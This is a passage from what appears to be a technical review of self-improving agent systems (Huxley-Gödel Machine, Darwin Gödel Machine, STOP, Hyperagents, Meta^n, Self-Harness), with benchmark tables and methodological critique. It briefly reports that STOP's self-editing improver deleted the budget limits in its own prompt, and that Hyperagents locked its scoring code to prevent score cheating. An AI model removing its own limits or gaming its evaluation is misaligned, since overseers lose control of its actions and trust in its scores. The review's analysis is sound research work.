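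| HGM | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

HGM's measure predicts best in every column, though its unweighted lead on SWE-bench Verified is small. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both use a version's own score as the predictor, yet their correlations differ, which suggests that each correlation was calculated from that system's own search tree. If so, differences between the trees could explain some of HGM's advantage.

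In the next comparison, each system started from the same agent and had 800 task attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 wrote the edits and the smaller GPT-5 mini did the tasks. On Polyglot, a large Qwen model wrote the edits and a small one did the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU hours | Polyglot | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
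| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only about two tasks on each benchmark. The time savings are much larger, but they don't necessarily come from choosing better parents. HGM runs edits and tests in parallel without waiting for either to finish, which would save time under other selection rules too. Fu and colleagues found that a similar arrangement produced most of the speedup in their system.

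In a longer search, HGM made 8,000 attempts at tasks from the full SWE-bench Verified set and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1% of 207 tasks outside the search set, drawn from the related benchmark SWE-bench Lite. The starting agent solved 34.8% of them, and SWE-agent, a leading human-designed harness, solved 39.6%.

Darzi and colleagues compared selection rules over more runs, with 12 for each pairing of two models and two benchmarks. HGM's rule beat a rule based on the parent's score in all four settings, by 0.9 to 3.6 points on held-out tasks. Every method used the same number of tests, but HGM tried 144 or 176 edits. The parent-score rule used most of its tests on 96 calibration edits and then tried only 24 more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how parents were chosen. A third method, which scored proposed edits before running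 them, beat HGM by 0.1 to 2.7 points.

### The theorem about the Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the original Gödel machine in 2003. According to *Goedel Machines*, the rewrites it proves useful are globally optimal, within the limits of what a formal system can prove. Wang, Piękos and colleagues show that a program with access to every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions without searching for proofs. Their theorem assumes that:

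- only the final agent's performance counts, with no reward along the way
- trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it runs or what happened before
- finding proofs uses none of the budget
- each self-modification costs exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

In this setting, the machine has its current agent and one modified child, and must keep one of them. The next modification starts from the agent it keeps, and it can't go back to the other. The value of keeping an agent is therefore the expected quality of the final agent in the line that starts from it. Because there is only one line, this value equals the agent's CMP. The optimal decision is to keep the agent with the higher CMP. If the two are equal, the machine keeps the parent.

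The proof is short because CMP, by definition, includes the information the Gödel machine needs. The theorem explains why CMP is a sensible target, but it doesn't show that pooled pass rates estimate CMP well, a claim that rests on the experiments.

### Better edits with the same selection rule

Choosing a good parent helps only if the next edit improves it. The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu and colleagues, August 2026) keeps HGM's rule for choosing versions but changes the evidence used for each edit. HGM bases an edit on one failed trace, while the Mendel Gödel Machine can also use the comparisons across tasks and between versions described earlier.

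Both systems ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, started from the same agent, and had 200 task attempts and 24 edits. The last two rows show how agents developed on Polyglot performed on other benchmarks without further edits.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | HGM | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro subset | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
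| SWE-bench Multilingual subset | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The 15-point gap on Polyglot is far larger than HGM's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine, though the models differ between the two experiments. Besides changing the edits, the Mendel Gödel Machine tests versions more often on tasks that some version has already failed. Its Polyglot score fell to 79.7% without comparisons across tasks and to 74.6% without comparisons between versions. These drops suggest that the comparisons matter, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources allowed few repeat runs.

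A single failed trace may give an editor little direction. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, examined 145 edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs. The edits repaired the failure that prompted them 8.3% of the time and the parent agent's other failures 11.6% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the edits targeted the problem the system had diagnosed.

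Comparing traces also helps only if the model can work out from them why an attempt failed. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that a model with stronger coding but weaker general reasoning might improve itself less. That would clearly show that skill at coding differs from skill at self-improvement, but they did not test it.

### What descendants' scores measure

A version's descendants can score well even if it isn't good at improving agents, because they also inherit its code. In HGM, each version edits its own code, so choosing a different parent changes both the agent making the edits and the code it starts from.

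In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, child agents inherited much of their parents' performance. Rong He estimates that if one parent scored 10 points higher than another, its child scored about 6.5 points higher on average. Edits to better parents did not produce larger gains, and if anything the gains were slightly smaller. A simulation in which edits had an average effect of zero, and selection kept the lucky ones, typically reached a top score of 51%, close to the real run's 50%. The simulation used figures from the same logs, so it shows only that selection could have produced the rise without better editing.

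Self-editing produced more working agents than the frozen starting editor did, and the gap grew over the run. The share of edits that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second with self-editing, but fell from 42% to 23% with the frozen editor. This gave the search more candidates, but there is no evidence that the improved agents' working edits were more valuable. The frozen-editor comparison is therefore more limited evidence about the overlap assumption.

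Luck also weakens the link between a version's score and its descendants' scores. Fu and colleagues point out that HGM tests versions on different random tasks, so one that gets easy tasks can score well by chance. In their TerminalBench search, the top scorer solved 19 of 50 tasks but averaged 28.1% in three runs of the full benchmark, less than the starting agent's 29.2%. Another version solved 18 of the 50 and averaged 36.7%. A lucky version's children will probably score lower than it did, even if it edits well. A clade has more test results than a single version, so HGM's measure may predict better partly because it is less noisy.

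Subtracting the parent's score from the child's would remove some of the effect of inheritance, but it favors weak parents, which have more room to improve. It also penalizes parents whose scores were inflated by luck, because their children's gains look smaller. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured gains this way in four pools of four agents, covering banking and command-line tasks. The same editing process produced three children from each parent. In none of the pools did the top scorer's children gain the most on average. With four parents per pool, this would happen about one time in three if parents' scores were unrelated to their children's gains, and noise in the parents' scores makes it more likely.

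Score-based selection rules found the parent with the largest average gain 56% to 60% of the time on the command-line tasks, compared with 25% for random choice. On the banking tasks, they did worse than random choice, finding that parent only 9% to 18% of the time. Since the editing process was fixed, the parents' skill as editors can't explain these differences.

The same mismatch appears even when the parents aren't agents. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a search for better training algorithms. The search keeps three parents in each round, and in 11 of 21 rounds, the parent with the strongest eventual descendant was not the top scorer. These parents are algorithms and can't edit anything, so differences in improvement skill can't explain the mismatch. A similar mismatch among agents therefore doesn't by itself show that task skill and improvement skill are separate.

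A direct test would give several versions the same agent to edit and compare the results, as Srikanth and colleagues did with two editors in their ignition test. Wang, Piękos and colleagues did not run such a test on the versions HGM selected, so it is unclear whether those versions are better at editing or their code is a better starting point for edits.

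## A meta-agent that can rewrite itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets a coding agent rewrite its own code, but a hand-written diagnostic step still determines what to change. In AutoAgent and Meta-Harness, the meta-agent doesn't change. If improving an agent takes different skills from doing its task, a builder may want a system that works on the improvement skills directly, instead of hoping they rise with the task score.

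### The regress

A fixed meta-agent can improve a task agent only in the ways its own design allows. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) hypothesizes that a search stalls once the same style of diagnosis keeps failing and nothing in the loop can revise that style.

One remedy is to put another editor above the first. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) treats the improvement loop as another harness, Λ = (W, H⁰, V, E), where W is the agent that does the work, H⁰ is its starting harness, V is the agent that evaluates its runs and E is the agent that edits the harness. A "meta-evolution agent" then rewrites Λ so that the loop finds good harnesses faster across many kinds of tasks. But people still have to write the meta-evolution agent, and only another agent above it could fix its blind spots. Zhang and colleagues call this an infinite regress, because each new level moves the limit up without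 removing it.

The argument shows that a fixed meta-agent sets some limit, but the limit may be high. A general coding agent such as Claude Code can write almost any program, and a search may run out of money or room for improvement long before it reaches the meta-agent's limits. Experiments are needed to measure how much a fixed meta-agent limits improvement in practice.

### Two early answers

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can improve itself without a level above it. Its code, p, contains a solver that interacts with the environment and a proof searcher that looks for useful rewrites. The proof searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment and a utility function, such as expected future reward. It generates candidate rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a particular rewrite now has higher utility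 than leaving p unchanged. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of p, including the proof searcher. Because the part that approves changes can itself be changed, the design avoids a regress of higher levels.

The value of leaving p alone includes everything the unchanged program might find later, such as a better rewrite, so the machine won't make a small improvement if waiting has more value. But the machine has to ignore any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove with its axioms, time and memory, and nobody knows how to prove that a new prompt will make a language model fix more bugs.

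Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used test scores instead of proofs. An improver I is a program that takes a utility function u, a solution s and a language model L, and tries to return a better solution, s′ = I(u, s, L). The starting improver simply asks the model for several new versions and returns the one with the highest score. To score the improver itself, Zelikman and colleagues average the scores of the solutions it produces over a set of tasks D:

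û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over all (u, s) in D

Suppose an improver works on three programs and returns versions that score 0.55, 0.50 and 0.75. Its own score is the average, 0.60. Since an improver is also a program with a score, it can be its own input:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

If the improver in the example writes a version of itself whose solutions score 0.70, 0.55 and 0.85, the new version scores 0.70 and replaces the current one. *Skill^∞* (2026) applies the same idea to written skills. It scores a "meta-skill", the instructions for improving other skills, by the average gain of the skills it improves. The meta-agent then follows the meta-skill to revise the meta-skill itself.

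The main test of STOP was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string's label depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and the solution has to predict the labels of new strings. Over one to three rounds of self-improvement, average accuracy on new instances rose with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used established search methods, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. Without further changes, one of the better improvers also beat the starting improver on five other tasks, with gains from 1.5 points on an assignment problem to 54 points on a set of logic puzzles.

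Zelikman and colleagues warn that an improver can get better at these tasks without getting better at improving itself. STOP relies on a milder version of the overlap assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both jobs in STOP consist of improving a program, but one program solves a puzzle and the other searches for solutions.

Later versions of STOP's improver deleted the limits on its budget, a problem any self-editing system has to deal with. Zelikman and colleagues had put these limits in the improver's own prompt. They then moved the limits to the description of the scoring function, which the improver reads but doesn't edit.

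### One program that contains both agents

Zhang and colleagues published *Hyperagents* in March 2026 and revised it in November. A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains both a task agent and a meta-agent. The initial version is deliberately simple. Its task agent sends each task to a language model once and returns the response. Its meta-agent has a command line, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase, which includes the meta-agent's own code.

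The loop keeps the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine:

```
archive = starting hyperagent and its score
repeat for a set number of rounds:
    choose one or more parents from the archive
    for each parent a:
        child = a.modify(a, archive)   # a's meta-agent edits a copy of a
        test child on the tasks
        if child runs:
            add child and its score to the archive
```

The experiments compare this with other systems that differ mainly in the line that creates the child:

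| System | How it creates a child of a | What can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | a.modify(a, archive) | Task agent and meta-agent |
| Frozen meta-agent | a₀.modify(a, archive), where a₀ is the starting version | Task agent only |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | a.modify(a, instruction), where a fixed diagnostic step writes the instruction | Coding agent, but not the diagnosis |

An edit to the meta-agent usually takes longer to raise the score than an edit to the task agent. Suppose that in round 12 a hyperagent produces a child whose meta-agent has a new function that lists the tasks the previous version failed. The child answers every question as its parent did, so its score doesn't change. In round 20, the loop happens to choose that child as a parent. Its meta-agent uses the list to repair one of the failures, and the score rises. A loop that kept only edits with an immediate gain would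 have discarded the function in round 12.

The hyperagent cannot change the model, the tasks, the scoring code, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues fixed these for safety, to prevent cheating on the score and to keep runs comparable. They point out that every real system has some part it cannot change, if only its hardware, and that hyperagents leave less fixed by making the meta-agent editable. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) keeps more fixed, loading its top-level editor from a template that no agent can change.

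In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues also made the rule for choosing parents editable. The search started with random choice, which the meta-agents soon replaced with a well-known method that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. The average test score over two domains was 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with a hand-designed rule. With five runs each, none of these differences is statistically significant.

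### Results outside coding

On Polyglot, the set of programming exercises, hyperagents did nearly as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same models and number of rounds. Their median score on the full benchmark over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, four points below the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score. But that system had a diagnostic step that people had written for coding.

The more important tests used two domains where the task is less like editing an agent. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function, a short program that scores the movements of a simulated four-legged robot, and a learning algorithm then trains the robot to score highly. During the search, the robot had to walk forward at a set speed. In the final test, it had to raise its torso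 as high as possible. Jumping achieves this best, but a reward for height alone teaches the robot to stand still and tall.

Each search ran for 100 rounds on both domains at once. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made the edits and wrote the reward functions, and GPT-4o reviewed the papers. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
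|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Frozen meta-agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unmodified | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
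| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting task agent had no code to put the model's answers into the required format, so the scoring program rejected them all. The zeros in paper review therefore don't mean that the model couldn't judge papers. One version that accepted 99% of papers had an accuracy of 49%, which suggests that getting the format right and always giving the same answer would score about half. Measured from that baseline, hyperagents gained around 22 points rather than 71, and the customized Darwin Gödel Machine gained around 10. The scoring rule also exaggerated early failures, because an agent that failed a short trial in either domain got zero on the remaining search tasks in both.

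Oddly, in at least three of the frozen meta-agent's five runs, 100 rounds of edits by a strong coding model didn't fix the output format. This is probably because the starting instruction doesn't tell the meta-agent to improve anything or to read the past results, though the meta-agent is given their location. A person could have added both instructions in a sentence or two. The comparison therefore shows that a meta-agent that edits itself beats a frozen one with almost no instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's frozen-editor test had the same weakness.

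The unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine is also a weak baseline here, because its diagnostic step is designed to find ways to improve "the agent's coding ability". For the customized version, Zhang and colleagues rewrote that step to cover the new task agent and its results. Hyperagents had higher medians than the customized version in both domains, but neither difference is statistically significant.

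The robot test shows how close the hyperagents and the customized version were. The customized version's median equals the score for standing tall, and many of its agents never got past that solution. The hyperagents' reward functions almost always made the robot jump, but this raised the median by only 0.024. Hyperagents clearly save labor, because nobody had to rewrite the improvement procedure for the new domains.

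Five runs per system are also few for a significance test. Zhang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five pairs of runs, the exact two-sided version can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so their reported values below 0.05 must come from a one-sided or approximate version. This matters little for the comparison between hyperagents and the frozen meta-agent in paper review, where the confidence intervals are far apart, but it would matter if the results were closer.

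### What the meta-agents added to themselves

The edits to the task agents were specific to each domain. In paper review, one version told the model to be a "rigorous" reviewer, which proved unreliable. A later version replaced this with a checklist of weaknesses, followed by fixed rules for accepting or rejecting. In robot reward design, the agent gradually built a description of the simulator that listed its variables, so the model stopped inventing new ones.

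The edits to the meta-agents were more general. One version added a function that read the latest result files and put the success rate into its own instructions. Another recorded every version's score and compared the average of the last five with the average of the five before. A third based its plan on how many rounds remained, trying large redesigns with more than five left and only safe repairs with two or fewer.

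In one run, the meta-agent also kept notes on its earlier attempts. According to these notes, version 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many good ones. Version 64 was better balanced and judged 61% correctly. Version 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta-agent concluded that an earlier attempt to make the reviewer fairer had gone too far, and it wrote explicit grounds for rejection into the next version.

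Experimenters in any field need this kind of record-keeping, and none of it is specific to papers or robots. It should therefore be useful for improving an agent in a domain the hyperagent has never seen.

### Moving the meta-agent to a new domain

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a measure called *improvement@k*, or imp@k. A meta-agent M starts from a task agent A and may create up to k new task agents, using a fixed procedure G for generating them. M can't change during the test. If E is the score on a task set T, and A₁ to Aₖ are the new agents, then

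imp@k(M, A, G, T) = max E(Aᵢ) − E(A)

In the experiments, the "best" agent is the one with the highest validation score, and E is its score on separate test tasks. If A scores 0.20 and the chosen agent scores 0.45 after 50 attempts, imp@50 is 0.25. Like the updating metric for comparing meta-agent models, imp@k measures the editor by the gain rather than the final score. It doesn't adjust for the same gain usually being harder to get near the top of the scale.

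The new domain was grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent receives the problem, a proposed solution, a reference solution and grading guidelines, and must match a human expert's grade of incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct. The grading ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet again made the edits.

From each of the five earlier runs on papers and robots, Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent. They chose it by its descendants' gains over its own score, counting a gain less the more generations it took:

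growth(i) = average of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d over all descendants j

Here α is an agent's score and d is the number of generations between i and j. If an agent scores 50%, its two children 60% and 55%, and its grandchild 70%, the discounted gains are 6, 3 and 7.2 points, and the agent's growth score is their average, 5.4. This resembles the clade score in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but it subtracts the ancestor's own performance. Selecting by growth score also means that the test used a promising hyperagent from each run rather than a typical one.

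The chosen hyperagents still carried both of their parts, and either part could have caused a gain. Zhang and colleagues therefore went through each one's history of code changes and removed the edits to one part or the other. This gave four conditions, each with five runs of 50 rounds:

| Moved to the new domain | imp@50 in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.0 |
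| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta-agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The meta-agent alone produced almost all of the benefit in all five runs. The task agent alone helped a lot in one run and little or not at all in the others.

This is direct evidence that the two capabilities can be separated. The chosen hyperagents started at or near zero in grading, so they had no head start at the task. The models, tasks and number of rounds were the same in every condition, and the meta-agent couldn't change during the test, so its results reflect what it had already learned. An agent could therefore have almost no skill at the new task and still be good at producing agents that could do it. The task agents, which had become much better at their earlier tasks, mostly lacked that ability. The experiment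 also separates an agent's skill as an editor from the value of its code as a starting point, which is the kind of test that was missing for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

The result supports Gu's explanation of why the roles differ, but not his conclusion that one agent can't do both. A single program had both capabilities and had written the code for both. The improvements that transferred to the new domain were in the harness code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made the edits in every condition, so the model could already use past results, and the improved meta-agents apparently got it to do so. Zhang and colleagues credit the score tracking and memory, but they base this on reading the code and didn't test the effect of removing each feature. A clearer instruction alone might have produced much of the gain.

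Format errors complicate this test too. The starting agent scored zero because its grades were in the wrong format. According to one evolved grader's instructions, roughly 35% of solutions deserve full marks, so an agent that gave every solution full marks in the right format would score about 0.35. The transferred meta-agents scored well above that, between 0.55 and 0.66, so they did more than fix the format. But that fix could account for more than half of the gain from 0.0 to 0.620.

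Agents from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine runs had a median imp@50 of 0.0 in the same domain. But they had to use a fixed diagnostic step, so this result doesn't show how they would have done choosing their own edits.

### Does the advantage last?

If better meta-agents produce still better meta-agents, a head start should grow over time. Zhang and colleagues ran full hyperagent searches on the grading task for 200 rounds, leaving the meta-agent free to keep changing. The searches reached a median of 0.640 when they began with the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 when they began with the bare starting version, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

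In the 50-round test, a transferred meta-agent that couldn't change had already reached 0.630. Running four times as many rounds and letting the meta-agent keep rewriting itself added one point. On this task, the transferred meta-agent saved a lot of time but didn't lead to a clearly better grader. It's unclear whether it also saved money, because the experiments count rounds, and an evolved meta-agent may make more model calls in each one.

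Both results were also below the 0.670 scored by ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader. When Zhang and colleagues started a search from that grader and a transferred meta-agent, the best result scored 0.700. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader correctly labeled more of the partial and almost correct solutions, which ProofAutoGrader had often marked as simply right or wrong, but slightly fewer of the correct ones. The average size of its errors barely changed.

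*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) measured the effect of an improved improver over several rounds, which it calls terms. In the second term, the updated improver added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original. By the fifth term, the gains had shrunk to 1.4 and 0.7 points, and the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. Improving the improver made each gain larger and delayed the plateau by one term, but the gains still shrank. These results come from one system with one budget. Hyperagents also level off within a few hundred rounds, which Zhang and colleagues think may be due to the fixed tasks and scoring.

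### Changing the model and changing the procedure

The transfer result seems to contradict *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, in which the best and worst of seven meta-agents differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. If some meta-agents have a real skill at improving agents and others lack it, the seven should have differed more.

*RSIFlow* (2026), a system that improves its own meta-agent, represents the meta-agent as a pair, M = (φ, H), where φ is the model and H is the harness around it. Only H changes as the system runs. In the two experiments, Lin and colleagues changed only φ, while Zhang and colleagues changed only H and got results ranging from nothing to a good grader.

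The two findings are compatible if a good procedure removes much of the difference between the models. In the invoice example, a procedure might give the meta-agent the failed traces and the correct answers and require one short instruction in return. Most models would then recognize that the task agent had confused days and months. If the procedure requires only some change to the code, even a strong model may use the round to edit a prompt that didn't cause the error.

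*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested this idea by replacing the whole meta-agent. One version ran on Claude Code and the other on DeepSeek Harness, a separate agent system, and the two shared no code. Both followed the same protocol for collecting evidence, locating faults, choosing which parts to edit and accepting the edits. The resulting task agents differed by 1.45 points over 86 tasks. Two runs of an identical agent could differ by about seven points, so the gap was well within the noise, but the test could also have missed a moderate difference. The meta-agents also made much the same repair from the same 16 failures, adding a record of which service requests a user had authorized and a check before acting on them.

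In STOP, the choice of model did matter. The model had to write the improvement procedure itself, and GPT-4 made it better while the weaker models made it worse. Together, the experiments suggest that the choice of model matters little when people supply a good procedure, and more when the model has to devise one. The evidence for the second claim is thin because it comes from three 2023 models working on small puzzles.

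The sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable, either. Lin and colleagues allowed only edits to text, started from working agents and averaged scores over the whole run. Zhang and colleagues allowed any edit to the code, started from an agent that couldn't format its answers and counted the best of up to 50 attempts. An experiment that tested several models with each of several procedures on the same tasks would show how much each contributes and whether a strong model can make up for a poor procedure. Until someone runs one, a builder with a weak self-improvement loop should probably revise the instructions and evidence given to the meta-agent before paying for a stronger model. The experience with the meta-agent's skill file in Meta-Harness also supports this.

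### How many levels are useful

Editing the meta-agent adds a second level of improvement above editing the task agent. A third level would improve how the system edits its meta-agent. In a hyperagent, the same code does both jobs, so there is no separate third level to build. According to *Meta^n* (Kim, Lee, Jwa and Kang, August 2026), systems that edit themselves must leave part of their editing mechanism unchanged to remain stable, which limits them to about two levels in practice.

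Meta^n adds levels differently, using a single operation, Ω, that reads a working agent's code and the traces of its runs. Ω then writes a new layer on top, consisting of a strategy step that runs before the agent starts and a library of functions the agent can call. On the next pass, Ω reads the agent together with its new layer and writes another. Ω never changes, so a bad edit can't damage it, but it has more to read each time. The search stops adding layers when they no longer raise the validation score, so the number of levels can differ from one task to another.

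Agents may need help with strategy. Turing Post describes a study by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere in which agents did 5,111 training runs to improve other models. The agents raised the average benchmark score from 10.4% to 23.0%, mostly by adjusting their initial plan. They tried a different strategy in only about 2% of cases. Memory and feedback improved their scores but didn't make them reconsider the plan, and human guidance changed only the initial plan. A layer that only sets strategy might try different strategies more often.

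Meta^n outperformed earlier self-improving agents on all eight families of benchmarks that Kim and colleagues tried, with two different models. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to make memorized skills of little use, it was the only system to score above zero. Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026) adds that the layers took on different roles without being instructed to. For example, one set strategy, another collected algorithms, and another sent tasks to suitable methods.

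These results favor more than two levels, but they don't remove the limit the regress argument describes. People wrote Ω, and if it misreads a certain kind of trace, it will do so at every layer. The extra layers may also use more computation on each task, in which case some of the gain would come from test-time scaling. According to Envisioning, most of the benefit of recursion came from the information each layer passes to the next. A single layer with the same information and computing budget would therefore be a good comparison for the full stack.

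## One model in both roles

The meta-agent and the task agent can call the same model even when they have separate instructions, tools and memory. If this works as well as using two models, giving the agents different roles is enough. Using one model might work better, because a model may be good at predicting its own behavior, or worse, because it may fail to detect its own mistakes.

A system classified as using an external coder can still have one model in both roles. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts self-improving systems by whether the same model or an "external coder" writes the edits. It puts *AutoSaddler* in the external-coder group, although *AutoSaddler*'s main experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 both to edit the harness and to do the tasks. The coder is a separate program that uses the same model.

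### Three roles for one model

In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, published in August 2026, Tailin Zhou runs one fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in three roles. The task agent plays text-based games through a harness, and the meta-agent rewrites that harness. A "meta-evolver" rewrites the meta-agent's strategy, including how to pick a version to edit and which results to keep. The roles have separate memories and tools, and the system rejects changes to files outside a role's own folder.

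Each round has four stages:

1. The meta-agent picks an earlier version from the archive and writes down why it chose that version, what should improve, and what result would prove the idea wrong.
2. It edits the harness and tests drafts on the games, with a limit of 80 steps. It decides for itself when to read code, run a test or stop.
3. It adds one or more drafts to the archive, not necessarily the top scorer, with a reason for each.
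4. The meta-evolver reads the history and revises the strategy for the next round.

After five rounds, the model picks one version for the final test. Luck affects scores in these games, so the search ranks versions by a cautious estimate:

r = μ − 0.5 × σ/√n

Here μ is the average score over n trials and σ is the standard deviation. A version that averages 0.60 over nine trials with a standard deviation of 0.30 gets 0.55. A steadier version that averages 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.09 gets 0.565 and ranks higher.

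The table gives final scores, as percentages of full progress, on five games from a benchmark called BALROG.

| Game | Initial harness | Evolved with a fixed strategy | Evolved with an editable strategy | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0 | 77.3 | 81.3 | 39.3 |
| Crafter | 11.6 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 33.0 |
| TextWorld | 40.0 | 46.0 | 65.0 | 25.0 |
| MiniHack | 0.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 15.0 |
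| NetHack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In Crafter, a survival game, the most useful edits showed the model facts that the game had left implicit, such as its rewards, its inventory and what it could craft.

These tests used the same tasks as the search, with new random seeds. Only a sixth game, BabaIsAI, had held-out tasks. On three groups of those puzzles, the evolved harness raised progress from 3% to 98%, from 18% to 100%, and from 0% to 36%. The fixed strategy did about as well, reaching 100%, 96% and 34%. The meta-evolver therefore helped on tasks the search had used but made little difference on held-out ones.

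Zhou concludes from the results that the search needs informative feedback and that a harness can't supply abilities the model lacks. NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, illustrates both limits. Its score stayed at zero, so the meta-agent couldn't tell a good edit from a bad one. But a very low starting score doesn't always prevent progress, since MiniHack improved from 0.8 and the third group of BabaIsAI puzzles improved from zero. It's unclear from the NetHack result alone whether better feedback would have helped or the model couldn't play the game.

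### Reasoning only during edits

Zhou turned off the model's extended reasoning, the long working-out it can write before answering, during play and set it to the highest level during edits. The initial and evolved agents both played without it, so an edit couldn't raise the score by making the model reason longer before each move.

This keeps the comparison between harnesses clean, but the meta-agent thinks much longer than the task agent, so in effect a stronger agent is editing a weaker one, even though both have the same weights. Some of the gain may also come from reasoning that the task agent could have done itself. For the hardest BabaIsAI puzzles, the meta-agent settled on a design in which the model chooses a target and ordinary pathfinding code works out the route. With reasoning on, the task agent might have planned more of its routes without help, and the new harness might have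 improved its results less.

To measure this, Zhou would have needed to test the initial and evolved harnesses with reasoning on as well as off. BALROG's public leaderboard gives a rough estimate of the effect of reasoning, because it lists two other models with and without it. Over the five games in the table, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's average from 42.1 to 42.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 50.3 to 51.8. In TextWorld they gained more, 7.6 and 9.2 points, but both did worse with reasoning in BabyAI. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash responds similarly, turning reasoning off makes the self-improvement look somewhat larger in TextWorld but explains little of the 39-point gain in BabyAI.

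### Sharing the harness as well

In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the meta-agent used the same model as the task agent and ran in its current harness. This is the closest published counterpart to Gu's failed attempt to have one agent improve itself.

In each round, the agent attempts the search tasks and an evaluation system sorts the failures. It groups failures together only if they match on what the grader rejected, how the agent's behavior contributed, and which general habit was responsible. Two timeouts would belong in different groups if the agent kept repeating a failed command in one and never stopped exploring in the other. The model, running under its current harness, then receives a new instruction to read these groups and propose several small, distinct edits.

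The system tests every edit on the search tasks and on a second set whose traces the meta-agent never sees. It accepts an edit only if the number of passes rises on at least one set and falls on neither. It rejects an edit that fixes three tasks in one set but breaks one in the other, even though the total rises. The system merges the accepted edits into the next version.

The table gives the before and after pass rates for both sets. AppWorld consists of everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as requesting payments from friends.

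| Model in both roles | TerminalBench-2 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 46.0% → 52.5% | 48.6% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 22.5% → 52.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 52.0% → 55.5% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

Hangfan Zhang and colleagues call the second set held-out, but the system also uses it to choose which edits to keep, so it isn't an independent test. Scores rose on both sets in all nine cases, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the system rejects any edit that lowers either score. In the weakest case, GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified, the second-set score rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one extra pass in 66 attempts. But selection can't plausibly explain GLM-5's rise from 41.1% to 77.8% on the 90 second-set tasks in AppWorld.

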